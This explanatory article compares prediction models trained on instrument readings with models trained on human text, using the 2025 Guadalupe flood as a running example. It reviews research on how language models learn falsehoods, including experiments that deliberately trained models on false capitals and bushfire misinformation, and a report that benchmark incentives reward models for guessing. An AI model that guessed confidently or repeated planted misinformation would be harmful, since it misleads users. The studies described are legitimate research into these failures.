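# Training AI Prediction Models on Sensor Data Versus Text

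## Two ways for a prediction model to learn about the world

A prediction model is a computer program that learns from past records to give probabilities or values for observations that were not in those records. A weather model predicts tomorrow's temperature, a hydrological model predicts a river's flow later in the week, and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, gives a probability for every word that could come next in a text. The records come from two broad sources, instruments and people. A *sensor-trained model* is trained on readings or images from instruments such as thermometers, satellites, cameras and heart monitors. A *text-trained model* is trained mainly on things people wrote, such as articles, reports, books and posts.

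The difference matters because people write down many things that are false. They repeat rumours, round numbers up and leave out whatever seemed too dull to report. Training on sensor readings avoids these errors, but instruments drift and break, and the readings depend on where people choose to put them. Sensors also don't directly measure much of what people want to predict, such as verdicts, bankruptcies and elections.

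### How training works

During training, a program withholds part of the data and has the model predict it. The withheld part is the next token (a word or piece of a word) for a language model, and may be the flow at a gauge for a river model. A formula called the loss measures how far the prediction was from the withheld value, and the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats these steps on one example after another, many thousands or billions of times.

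The usual loss for words is cross-entropy. For a single word it equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose the text is "the river rose 26 feet in 45" and the next word is "minutes". A model that gave "minutes" a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and a model that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6. A common loss for numbers is squared error. If a sensor reads 22 feet, a prediction of 20 feet has a loss of 4, and a prediction of 12 feet has a loss of 100. Over many examples, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Squared error is lowest when the model outputs the average of the values recorded in the same circumstances.

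The losses used for words and numbers are sometimes similar. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a river model that outputs a probability distribution for each day's flow. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the density it gave to the measured flow, which is closely related to a language model's loss. None of these losses contains a term for truth. "Minutes" is still the right next word if the sentence about the river is false, and a gauge's raised reading is still the right answer if weeds have pushed up the water around it.

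### The observation channel

The *observation channel* is everything that happens between a state of the world and the record of it in the training data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a work on the safety of language models, compares it to a camera. The paper begins with a model that predicts what a camera will show. The camera's images may mislead if someone has tampered with it. The paper then argues that training a language model on text is essentially the same. The language model's "camera" is the whole procedure that produced its data. Events happen in the world, some leave a trace on the internet, a program scrapes and filters the pages, and another program cuts the text into tokens.

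On this view, a good predictor has to model the camera as well as the world, since both shape the next observation. To predict a news story about a flood, a model has to learn some regularities about rivers and some about reporters, such as whom they quote and how early they publish. The camera also limits what a model can learn. In one of the paper's illustrations, the camera hangs on a wall that never appears in the picture. Similarly, a model can't learn about something that leaves no trace in its training data. Models that also handle images and video have wider cameras, in the paper's terms, but the limit still applies.

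A model of camera frames predicts later frames from earlier ones, so its predictions follow the order of events. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it on the page, and that order is not the order of events. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat the date of a text as another hidden fact that the model has to estimate.

### One flood, two channels

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River in Texas flooded after a storm stalled over the hills. *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves* (Bose, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) puts the death toll of the wider flood at 137. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has a gauge at Hunt, where the river's two forks meet. The gauge read 7.69 feet at 1:15 am, according to USGS data reported by Fox 4 (2025). It reached 10 feet at 3:00, 22 feet at 4:05 and 37.52 feet (11.4 metres) at 5:10, after which the readings stopped.

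The National Weather Service's *July 2025 Monthly Hydrologic and Flood Stage Report (E5/E3)* (Morris, 2025) lists the crest as 37.52 feet, with the note "gage destroyed". Bose and colleagues point out that the water was still rising almost linearly when the gauge failed. The official crest is therefore the height at which the gauge broke, and the river probably rose higher.

Flow is harder to record than water level. Hydrologists commonly derive it from the level using a rating curve, a fitted relation between the two. *A comparison of methods for streamflow uncertainty estimation* compared seven methods of estimating the uncertainty in such curves, and their estimates differed widely, particularly for high and low flows. The peak flow figure at Hunt, 8,892 cubic metres per second, comes from high-water marks that surveyors measured afterwards, and Bose and colleagues regard it as a likely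 lower bound.

Gauges also have less dramatic faults. USGS warns that water plants, debris or rocks can raise the water level near a gauge, which makes the computed flow too high. Sources can also report different values for the same reading. At Kerrville, downstream of Hunt, USA Today found a maximum of 34.29 feet at 6:45 am in provisional USGS data, while Morris gives 37.48 feet for the same time. A gauge also measures the water only at its own location. The one at Hunt was about five miles downstream of Camp Mystic, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), and 27 people died at the camp. Tide gauges are limited in the same way. PreventionWeb notes that they sit offshore and miss the rain runoff and poor drainage that also flood coastal streets.

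News reports pass through more people than sensor readings do. The Texas Tribune's *In Texas region prone to catastrophic floods, questions grow* (2025) quoted Bob Fogarty, a Weather Service meteorologist, who said the Hunt gauge recorded 29½ feet before the water covered it and it failed. That is eight feet below the later figure. It would have put the flood between the peaks of 1987 (28.38 feet) and 1932 (36.60 feet), which probably explains why The Watchers' same-day article, *Multiple fatalities reported as historic floods strike Kerrville, Texas* (2025), called the level the second-highest on record. Later documents corrected both the height and the ranking, but the early pages are still online, where a scraper can collect them.

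A different error came from Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, whom the Kerr County Lead quoted as saying that the river rose 26 feet in 45 minutes "from what had been a dry bed", after rain of 12 inches or more per hour. The radar estimates in Bose and colleagues peak near 4 inches per hour, and the Survey's charts, which the same news article describes, show the river flowing normally for days beforehand. The 26-foot figure may well be right for Comfort, further downstream, where Bose and colleagues place it. But NASA's *Tracking Weather Extremes* (2025), a page published almost six months after the flood, places it at Hunt, and the gauge readings rule that out. To rise 26 feet and end at 37.52 feet, the river would have had to start at 11.52 feet. It had already reached 22 feet by 65 minutes before the last reading.

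Some reports in the text disagree without being wrong. New Hampshire Public Radio reported a rise of more than 25 feet in two hours, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 29 feet in three. Both fit the gauge record because they cover different parts of the night. Other figures differ because they were early. Officials first counted more than 160 people missing in Kerr County, according to Associated Press' *Officials say 3 people still missing from deadly July 4 Texas floods* (2025).

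Still, newspapers contain information that a gauge can't record. The Texas Tribune reported that forecasters issued the first flash flood warning at 1:14 am and declared an emergency at 4:03, and what county officials said when reporters asked why nobody had evacuated the camps. A model trained only on the Hunt readings could learn how fast the Guadalupe rises, but nothing about who would be sleeping beside it.

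### Random and systematic error

*Random error* varies independently from record to record, so it shrinks in an average. *Systematic error* recurs in the same direction or by the same rule, so more data do not remove it. In symbols, a record $x_i$ of a true value $t$ is

$$x_i = t + b + e_i,$$

where $b$ is the systematic part and $e_i$ the random part, with an average of zero and a typical size $\sigma$. The average of $n$ records is then $t + b$, give or take about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Imagine a gauge in a still pool. If ripples throw each reading off by a tenth of a foot, the average of a hundred readings is good to about a hundredth of a foot. If a branch has lodged against the gauge and raised the water there by half a foot, the average is half a foot too high after a hundred readings and after a million.

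The systematic part of a sensor's error can vary predictably. For example, a river gauge that works on ordinary days but breaks in the greatest floods has no error most of the time and reads too low when the river is highest. A model trained on data from many such gauges would learn that floods stop rising sooner than they do.

The Guadalupe records show that both instruments and people can make random and systematic errors. If a hundred witnesses each guessed the height of the water on their own, much of the variation in their guesses would cancel in the average. But a hundred web pages that copy one speech all repeat its error, so their average is still 26 feet in 45 minutes. Averaging reduces errors only when they are independent across records, whether those records come from a gauge network or a newspaper archive.

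### Between raw readings and free text

Records vary in how many human decisions go into them, with gauge readings near the low end of the range and newspaper stories near the high end.

| Kind of record | Example for a flood | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | Water level at Hunt every five minutes | Choice of site and instrument, repairs |
| Processed product | Flow from a rating curve; a *reanalysis*, which is a gridded weather history made by combining past observations with a physics model | Also the formulas, the physics model and the corrections |
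| Reading with a human label | Satellite image on which an analyst has outlined the water | Also the analyst's judgement, which becomes the value to learn |
| Official statistic | Deaths in Kerr County | Definitions, and which cases reach the office that counts |
| Free text | News article, speech, social media post | What the writer saw, believed, copied and left out |

Most working systems draw on several rows at once. Two flood models from Google are useful to compare because they use the same type of neural network and much the same weather inputs, and differ mainly in what they learn to predict. Nearing and colleagues trained their river model to predict the measured flow at 5,680 gauges. Its inputs were weather forecasts, a reanalysis, rainfall estimates from satellites and rain gauges, and maps of each river basin. In tests on gauges and years withheld from training, it forecast extreme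 floods up to five days ahead about as reliably as, or more reliably than, the leading global system identified them on the day itself.

No such record exists for flash floods in cities, which mostly happen far from any stream gauge. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a second model, which has measured inputs but got its training answers from the news. Google's language model Gemini produced those answers by reading articles in 80 languages, separating actual floods from warnings and policy debates, and working out where and when each flood took place. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) reports that this produced 2.6 million records. Human reviewers found 60% of the extracted events correct in both place and time, and 82% close enough to be useful. A conference abstract, *Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and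 colleagues, 2026), gives about 800,000 events and an estimated precision of 75%.

Some of the mistakes in those answers are probably close to random, such as a date that falls a day early in one article and a day late in another, but the gaps are systematic. The abstract lists "recency-, population-, and coverage-bias". The number of recorded floods rises steeply as more news is digitised, so a simple count would show an increase in floods that was due to newspapers going online. Google limited the first release to areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre, where news coverage is dense. The gaps also distort the test results, because Zlydenko and Cohen scored the model against the same news records. A correct alert for a flood that no newspaper had covered counted as a false alarm, and a manual check of 100 alerts per continent found many such cases.

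Gauge data also has gaps. Only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have a gauge, and Nearing and colleagues found that the length of a country's public flow record rises strongly with its national income. A poor rural valley can therefore be missing from both the text and gauge datasets. Satellites fill only some of these gaps, because clouds hide the ground, a short flood can begin and end between two passes, and the archives tend to record large, long-lasting floods.

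*Grounding* means tying a model's training to measurements or outcomes rather than to descriptions alone. (Philosophers use the same word for the problem of how symbols get their meaning.) Google's river model is grounded in both its inputs and its target, while the flash-flood model is grounded mainly in its inputs. A language model trained on web text is grounded only to the extent that people copied readings into what they wrote. The value of grounding depends on three questions. The first is whether learning from measurements keeps human falsehoods out of a model, or whether they return through the labels and the choice of what to measure. The second is what limits a model that learns only from readings. The third is which prediction tasks benefit from measurements, since much of what people want to know about a flood, such as who received the warning, is recorded only in words.

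## How models trained on text take on human falsehoods

A text-trained model learns how often people write each answer to a question, whether or not the answer is true. Suppose 70% of the web pages that answer some question repeat a myth, 30% give the right answer, and nothing earlier on the page hints at which will follow. If a model gives the myth a probability of $p$, its average cross-entropy is

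$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p).$$

The slope of this curve, $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.7$, where the loss is 0.61. A model that gave the myth a probability of only 1% would have a loss of 3.23, so further training would raise that probability. With any number of competing answers, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the answers' frequencies in the training text, which is called *frequency matching*.

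Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model produces these outputs too often or too rarely compared with the training text, scaling their probabilities down or up, respectively, would reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. They call the copying of factual errors from the text "garbage in, garbage out".

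"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that models make errors even when the training text contains none. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. Invented errors like these vary between attempts, much as random error does. Asking again can therefore expose them, but it is less likely to expose a myth copied from the web, which the model tends to repeat.

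### Why models often do better than the pages they learn from

Chatbots usually output one of their most probable answers, which filters out scattered mistakes. Suppose 40% of pages give the right answer and the other 60% are split evenly among 30 wrong ones. Each wrong answer appears on only 2% of pages, so the right answer is by far the most probable even though most pages are wrong. Like averaging many gauge readings, this removes errors that differ from page to page. It makes shared errors worse, because a myth on 70% of pages can become the answer every time.

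A model's prediction also depends on the text that comes before it. If three quarters of the pages are forum posts, 90% of which repeat the myth, and the rest are textbooks, 10% of which do, the overall figure is still 70%. But a model that can recognise a textbook should give the myth a probability of only 10% in one. A question phrased like an exam may therefore get a correct answer more often than the overall figure suggests.

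Finally, many correct answers follow from a rule that the model can learn from other examples. Correct multiplications all follow the rules of arithmetic, unlike careless mistakes, which have little in common. One might therefore hope that training favours the truth, and researchers can test whether it does.

### Errors that follow a rule

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of training data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type, such as factoring or differentiation.

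Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, 12 on average in the random condition, and measured how much of the total probability went to the correct one:

$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}.$$

Here $s$ is the share, $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities of the wrong ones. A model that only matched frequencies would score exactly 50%, because half of the solutions in its training data were correct. A more common measure, pair accuracy, is the percentage of problems on which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than it gives one particular wrong solution.

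| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: share | Random errors: pair accuracy | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Pair accuracy greatly overstates the preference for truth. If a frequency-matching model gives the correct solution 50% of its probability and spreads the rest over 12 errors, each error gets about 4%, so the correct solution wins nearly every pair. Measuring the correct solution's share of the probability corrects for this, and at 86 million parameters that share was still 59.0%. The smaller models' shares were low probably because those models were weak at maths, rather than because they preferred errors. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without any wrong solutions still gave them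 a third of its probability.

When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. They preferred the correct solution in slightly under 50% of pairs because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings get more probability. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the figure was 46.7% to 49.3%. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the truth, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs with 60% of solutions false, and in 90% with 80% false. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the models gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would get if probability matched frequency.

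Krestnikov first suspected that models prefer whichever set of answers they can store most compactly, but withdrew that claim when two experiments failed to support it. A complicated false rule with 64 stored constants did about as well as one with four. The result depended instead on whether the model could predict the error. In another experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the wrong solution added one of ten fixed offsets to a product, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which offset. The correct answer's share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%, compared with 54.5% to 56.8% when the generator chose errors at random and close to 50% for a single false rule.

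This last result may only mean that the models became less sure of the arithmetic. They still gave the correct answer more probability than the specific wrong answer in the training data. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had 65.1% of the probability the two shared. One simple false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, also did worse than the others, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. The models are small and learned almost nothing but maths, although a test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result. Models did not favour the original paragraphs over versions in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo".

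The experiments still suggest that training on text can filter out some random errors, even when they are as common as the truth, but doesn't reliably filter out errors that follow a rule. Many human falsehoods follow a rule because people copy them from one another or derive them from the same mistaken idea.

### From false documents to decisions

A model that repeats a falsehood may not use it consistently. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained eight existing models on text with 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models got the same text with the true capitals. In direct comparisons, the misinformed models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

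The models then played a game in which their answers to factual questions determined a decision. A board showed eight cities, and the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the city that best fit the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for the misinformed models than for the controls.

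Part of this gap comes from the game, since the rule can correct any single wrong answer, but the gap also appeared in individual answers. On a question that separated the two cities, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for its controls. Counting only choices of the false capital would understate the damage from the false training. Google's Gemma 2 9B chose the right city 61.7% of the time, down from 88.1%, while its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. The rule can pick a third city when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin.

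The same study used real misinformation about Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook users misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on text in which such posts made up under 2% of the tokens, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13.

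A second test separated the number from the wording. Passages that described 24 "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58% of answers, while passages with the number 183 and accurate wording about charges never did. Both tests used small samples. The first test's result varied from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 between training runs, and the second test used 12 answers for each kind of passage. Still, the second test suggests that fact-checkers who search a model's answers for a wrong number could miss the false story.

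### What sounds true

People often judge a claim by whether it sounds right, and a model might learn to do the same. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, built a "truthy answer" test to check for this. They showed models obvious claims correctly labeled true or false, then asked for the label of a less obvious claim. The test has 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that only tracks what sounds true can label all the examples correctly but fail the test.

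Wen and colleagues ran the test on OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models whose developers publish snapshots from throughout training. The models switched back and forth between what is true and what sounds true, even after trillions of tokens, rather than improving steadily as people commonly assume. Such switches can be sudden. On a simpler arithmetic test from the same study, OLMo3's 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks barely moved.

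Larger models used the better approach more often, but they also switched between the two, mostly on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues think the two approaches compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the latest batch of training data may determine which one it uses. If so, a model can have a fairly good notion of truth and still answer with what sounds plausible.

### Models trained on the past

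Researchers can easily spot known myths in a model's output, but a falsehood that nearly everyone believes is much harder to find because the people checking the model believe it too. Models trained only on old text help with this problem because present-day readers can recognize many of the errors that were common when the text was written.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained talkie, the largest such model at its release, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The two did about equally well on language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

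talkie's view of the future is that of its sources. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it describes a 2026 in which steamships connect London and New York in ten days. Asked about a second world war, it answered that none was coming, though it added that a spark could still set Europe alight. Levine and colleagues measured the effect with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. talkie gave lower probabilities to the wording of events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found the same pattern in their own model and several other historical ones, whereas a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed little change over time.

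Those tests measure knowledge rather than belief. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested moral views by having talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete sentences about 12 contested practices, sampling each answer 25 times. The models gave opposing answers on 10 of the 12. For marriage between people of different races, talkie's completion was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". On five of the eight questions from Gallup surveys, talkie's answer matched majority opinion in the oldest available poll.

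These figures don't measure the views of 1930 very precisely. The oldest polls were taken after talkie's cutoff, some of them decades after, and Yakura and colleagues chose questions on which people disagree. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and later training, and it often declined to take a side until the researchers restricted its options. The modern twin would be a fairer comparison with talkie, but Levine and colleagues compared only the two models' knowledge and skills.

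Historical models in other languages also inherit falsehoods from their training text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one imitated a demographic report with invented figures, including 700,000 foreign Jews in a province that had 82,000 Jews in all. Given a neutral news opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise warns that its model of classical Chinese reproduces the sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

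The effect also appears over shorter periods. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules”* (2025) describes models that were each given further training on novels from a single decade. The share of responses that portrayed women as leaders rose from 8% for models trained on novels from the 1950s to 22% for those trained on novels from the 2010s. The biases came mainly from the novels rather than from the models' design or earlier training.

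In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), six language models estimated temperatures from German weather descriptions written over several centuries. All six judged the past too warm, by an amount that depended on the era. Their estimates could still rise and fall with the real climate, so a high correlation hid the error. Adding more old documents would not remove this systematic error.

Digitizing talkie's training text, all of which came from paper, can introduce both kinds of error. Conventional scanning software garbles letters. In controlled tests, such text was only 30% as efficient for training as human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%. The garbling slowed learning but didn't teach any consistent falsehood. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues avoided it because it sometimes inserted modern facts, which talkie could then have learned.

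talkie still learned some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably from later introductions and misdated documents. *Chronologic* (2026) points out that publishers produced more books towards the end of the period, which helps explain why talkie sounds more modern than a typical nineteenth-century passage. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* argues that talkie represents history poorly and that its developers haven't published enough for others to reproduce their forecasting results. talkie is therefore a model of what survives in print from before 1931, plus some later material, rather than of what people at the time believed.

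### What people leave out

A model can get a wrong picture of the world from sentences that are all true. People rarely write down what everyone can see or already knows, so how often something appears in text can differ from how likely it is in the world. This gap is called *reporting bias*. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) traces the term to Gordon and Van Durme (2013).

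Suppose a river floods on one day in 1,000. Reporters cover 90% of the floods and mention the river on only 0.1% of ordinary days. Over a million days, they would write 900 reports of floods and 999 reports of ordinary days, so 47% of the reports would describe a flood. A model that matches the frequencies in the reports would put the chance of a flood on any given day at nearly half, even though every report is accurate. A water-level gauge avoids this problem because it also records the ordinary days.

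Image captions have the same bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that "yellow banana" is a less likely phrase than "green banana", since people seldom mention the usual colour. Models that learn from images and captions together can handle this example, because yellow looks much the same on a banana as on anything else. They have more trouble with relations that captions omit and pictures don't directly show, such as whether a photograph was taken before or after a game. Words for relations in time appear in only about 0.2% of the captions in one large dataset, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

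Frequency in the training data also predicts some errors in models that learn only from text. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examined colour bias, the tendency to favour the colour that text more often pairs with an object, in four open models. When the gap in training frequency between two colours grew by one standard deviation, the odds of a biased answer rose 5.7- to 9.3-fold, but the gap predicted only moderately well which individual answers would be biased.

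Stereotypes combine several of these problems. Some are false claims that many people repeat, and others come from who gets written about and in what roles. *Language models generate widespread intersectional biases* analysed 500,000 responses to open-ended prompts from five models of about 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to leave out characters from minority groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation, or to put them in subordinate roles. Fact-checking would not catch the omissions, because they contain no false statements.

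### Misconceptions in recent models

The best-known test of whether language models repeat human falsehoods is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022. It has 817 questions, many of them about common misconceptions. As *CHORD* (2026) explains, each question comes with lists of correct and incorrect answers, and a truthful response has to match the correct answers and avoid the incorrect ones. The benchmark helped to establish that language models repeat popular errors, but it is now mainly of historical interest, and it was not among the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025. Researchers still use it for small open models. *TriEval* (2026), for example, used 60 of its questions.

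Newer models rarely get plain factual questions wrong. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the chat version of Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 99.0% of a set of general factual questions correctly. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so they probably repeat few simple myths. But context can still lead a model to give false answers. Gemma answered 77.8% of questions about chakras (energy centres in some spiritual traditions) correctly with no prior conversation, and none of them after a conversation about chakras. After the same conversation, it still answered 95.0% of the general questions correctly. One would expect this of a model that has learned how different groups of people write, because a conversation among believers makes believers' answers more probable even when the facts are available to the model.

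### What later training and retrieval correct

After learning to predict text, most chatbots are trained further. People or other models rate their answers, and an algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. This deliberately moves the chatbots away from matching the frequencies in their training text. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It works less well on invented facts, because developers who aim for high benchmark scores end up rewarding guesses, since nine of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

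Ratings can correct only the errors that raters recognise. Raters in 1930 might well have approved of talkie's answer about marriage. Later training can also give a model its rater's habits. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an early version of talkie began to answer in lists, as modern chatbots do.

Correcting a model's answer may also leave other damage in place. Tian and Rizoiu further trained their misinformed models on the true capitals. When false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training text, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but chose the right city in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. Control models that had never learned the false capitals chose correctly in 88.4% of games after the same correction. When the original text had contained the true statements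 alongside the false ones, the corrected models chose correctly in 82.7% of games. The 10.8% result comes from three runs on one model, and other models lost accuracy in the game even without false training, so it isn't clear how common the problem is.

With retrieval, a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from them rather than from what it learned in training. This helps most with recent events and obscure facts, which the training text may cover badly or not at all. But the answer then depends on which documents the search returns, and those can also be wrong. Tian and Rizoiu recall that in 2020 Amazon's assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading websites. A chatbot asked how fast the Guadalupe rose at Hunt could answer correctly if its search returned the gauge readings. If the search returned NASA's page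 instead, the chatbot would probably repeat that page's figure of 26 feet in 45 minutes.

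## Which measurement errors average out and which are learned

Instruments don't copy rumours from one another, but many have consistent faults, and a model learns a consistent fault in a thermometer much as it learns a consistent falsehood in text. The reason lies in the loss. Like any record, a reading is the sum of the true state of the world, a systematic error and a random error:

$$y = s + b + e.$$

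Suppose a model outputs the value $f$ whenever its inputs are $x$ (a place and an hour, say). If $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all readings that go with those inputs, the model's average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2 \mid x] = (f - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x).$$

The last term is the scatter of the readings around their average, and no choice of $f$ changes it. The first term is zero when $f$ equals the average reading. Since $e$ averages zero, the average reading is $\mathbb{E}[s + b \mid x]$, the average of the true state plus the systematic error.

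If a tank of water is at exactly 20 degrees and a thermometer's readings average 2 degrees too high, with a random scatter of about 3 degrees, a model trained on 10,000 of these readings would output about 22. The random errors would shift the average reading by only about $3/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.03$ degrees. Training would move even a model that started at 20 toward 22, because its average squared error would be $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$ at 20 and 9 at 22.

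| Number of readings | Random part of the average | Offset | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.61 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 2 | 2.00 |

Nearly all the benefit of extra data comes from the first hundred readings. *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025) derives the same split for programs that learn to remove grain from computer-generated images using other grainy images as training targets. If the grain averages out to the right picture, the error it adds shrinks with more samples, while any bias stays the same size.

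### Random errors that do not cancel

Random error can turn into systematic error during processing. Suppose a river's flow is proportional to the square of its depth, the true depth is 10 feet, and readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1 foot. As more readings are taken, the average of their squares approaches $10^2 + 1^2 = 101$ rather than 100. Averaging the depths before squaring avoids most of this error.

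Noise in a model's inputs has a similar effect. Suppose true water temperatures vary by about 4 degrees around an average of 20, and a model has to estimate each one from a single reading with 3 degrees of noise and no offset. The loss is lowest when the model moves its estimate only $4^2/(4^2+3^2) = 64\%$ of the way from 20 towards the reading. Water that is really at 30 degrees then gets an average estimate of 26.4, so the model underestimates the hottest water on average, even though the thermometer has no systematic error.

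*Weak-lensing shear measurement with machine learning* (2018) deals with this problem in astronomy, where researchers measure slight distortions in images of galaxies. Its training data contain many noisy versions of each case. Training minimizes the network's average error across the versions of each case, rather than its error on each image, so the network learns to compensate for the noise.

A model can also add an offset. In least-squares training, the errors on the training data sum to zero once the model's constant term is at its best value. *Remember to correct the bias when using deep learning for regression!* (2022) points out that developers usually stop training a deep network before then, which can leave a small systematic error that accumulates when many predictions are summed. Adjusting the constant afterwards fixes this, but it only matches the model's average prediction to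 the average reading, so any offset in the readings remains.

### Why readings alone cannot reveal an offset

For any number $c$,

$$y = (s + c) + (b - c) + e.$$

A thermometer that runs 2 degrees high gives the same readings in water at 20 degrees as a perfect thermometer gives in water at 22 degrees. No loss computed from the readings can distinguish the two cases. Statisticians call a quantity like $b$ *unidentifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine its value. Separating $s$ from $b$ requires some other source of information.

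A calibration standard does this most directly, because it provides a case where $s$ is known. Melting ice is at 0 °C, so a thermometer whose readings in it average 2 °C has an offset of 2 °C. This result holds only for similar conditions, since a thermometer that is accurate in ice may still be wrong in hot sun.

Comparing two instruments reveals only the difference between their offsets, $b_1 - b_2$. If both share the same fault, the difference is zero and the comparison doesn't reveal it. The difference can also vary by place and over time, so a short comparison can mislead. *Recalculating the Surface Ocean CO2 Atlas (SOCAT)* compares sea temperatures from a large set of ocean measurements with a reference climate record. In the Southern Ocean, the average difference was about zero from 2000 to 2010 but grew rapidly after 2015, while in the South Pacific it stayed near 0.04 °C. *Global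 satellite-based sea and sea-ice surface temperatures since 1982* reports that satellite temperatures over Arctic sea ice were too low during the summer of one field campaign, and that a single year of checks can't show whether the problem is local or general.

Known physics can also help reveal measurement errors. If two streams join and nothing else flows in, the flow below the junction must equal the sum of the two above it. Gauges that read 40 and 60 upstream and 110 downstream can't all be right. But if the true flows are 40, 60 and 100 and all three gauges read 10% high, the readings of 44, 66 and 110 still add up, so this check can't detect the error.

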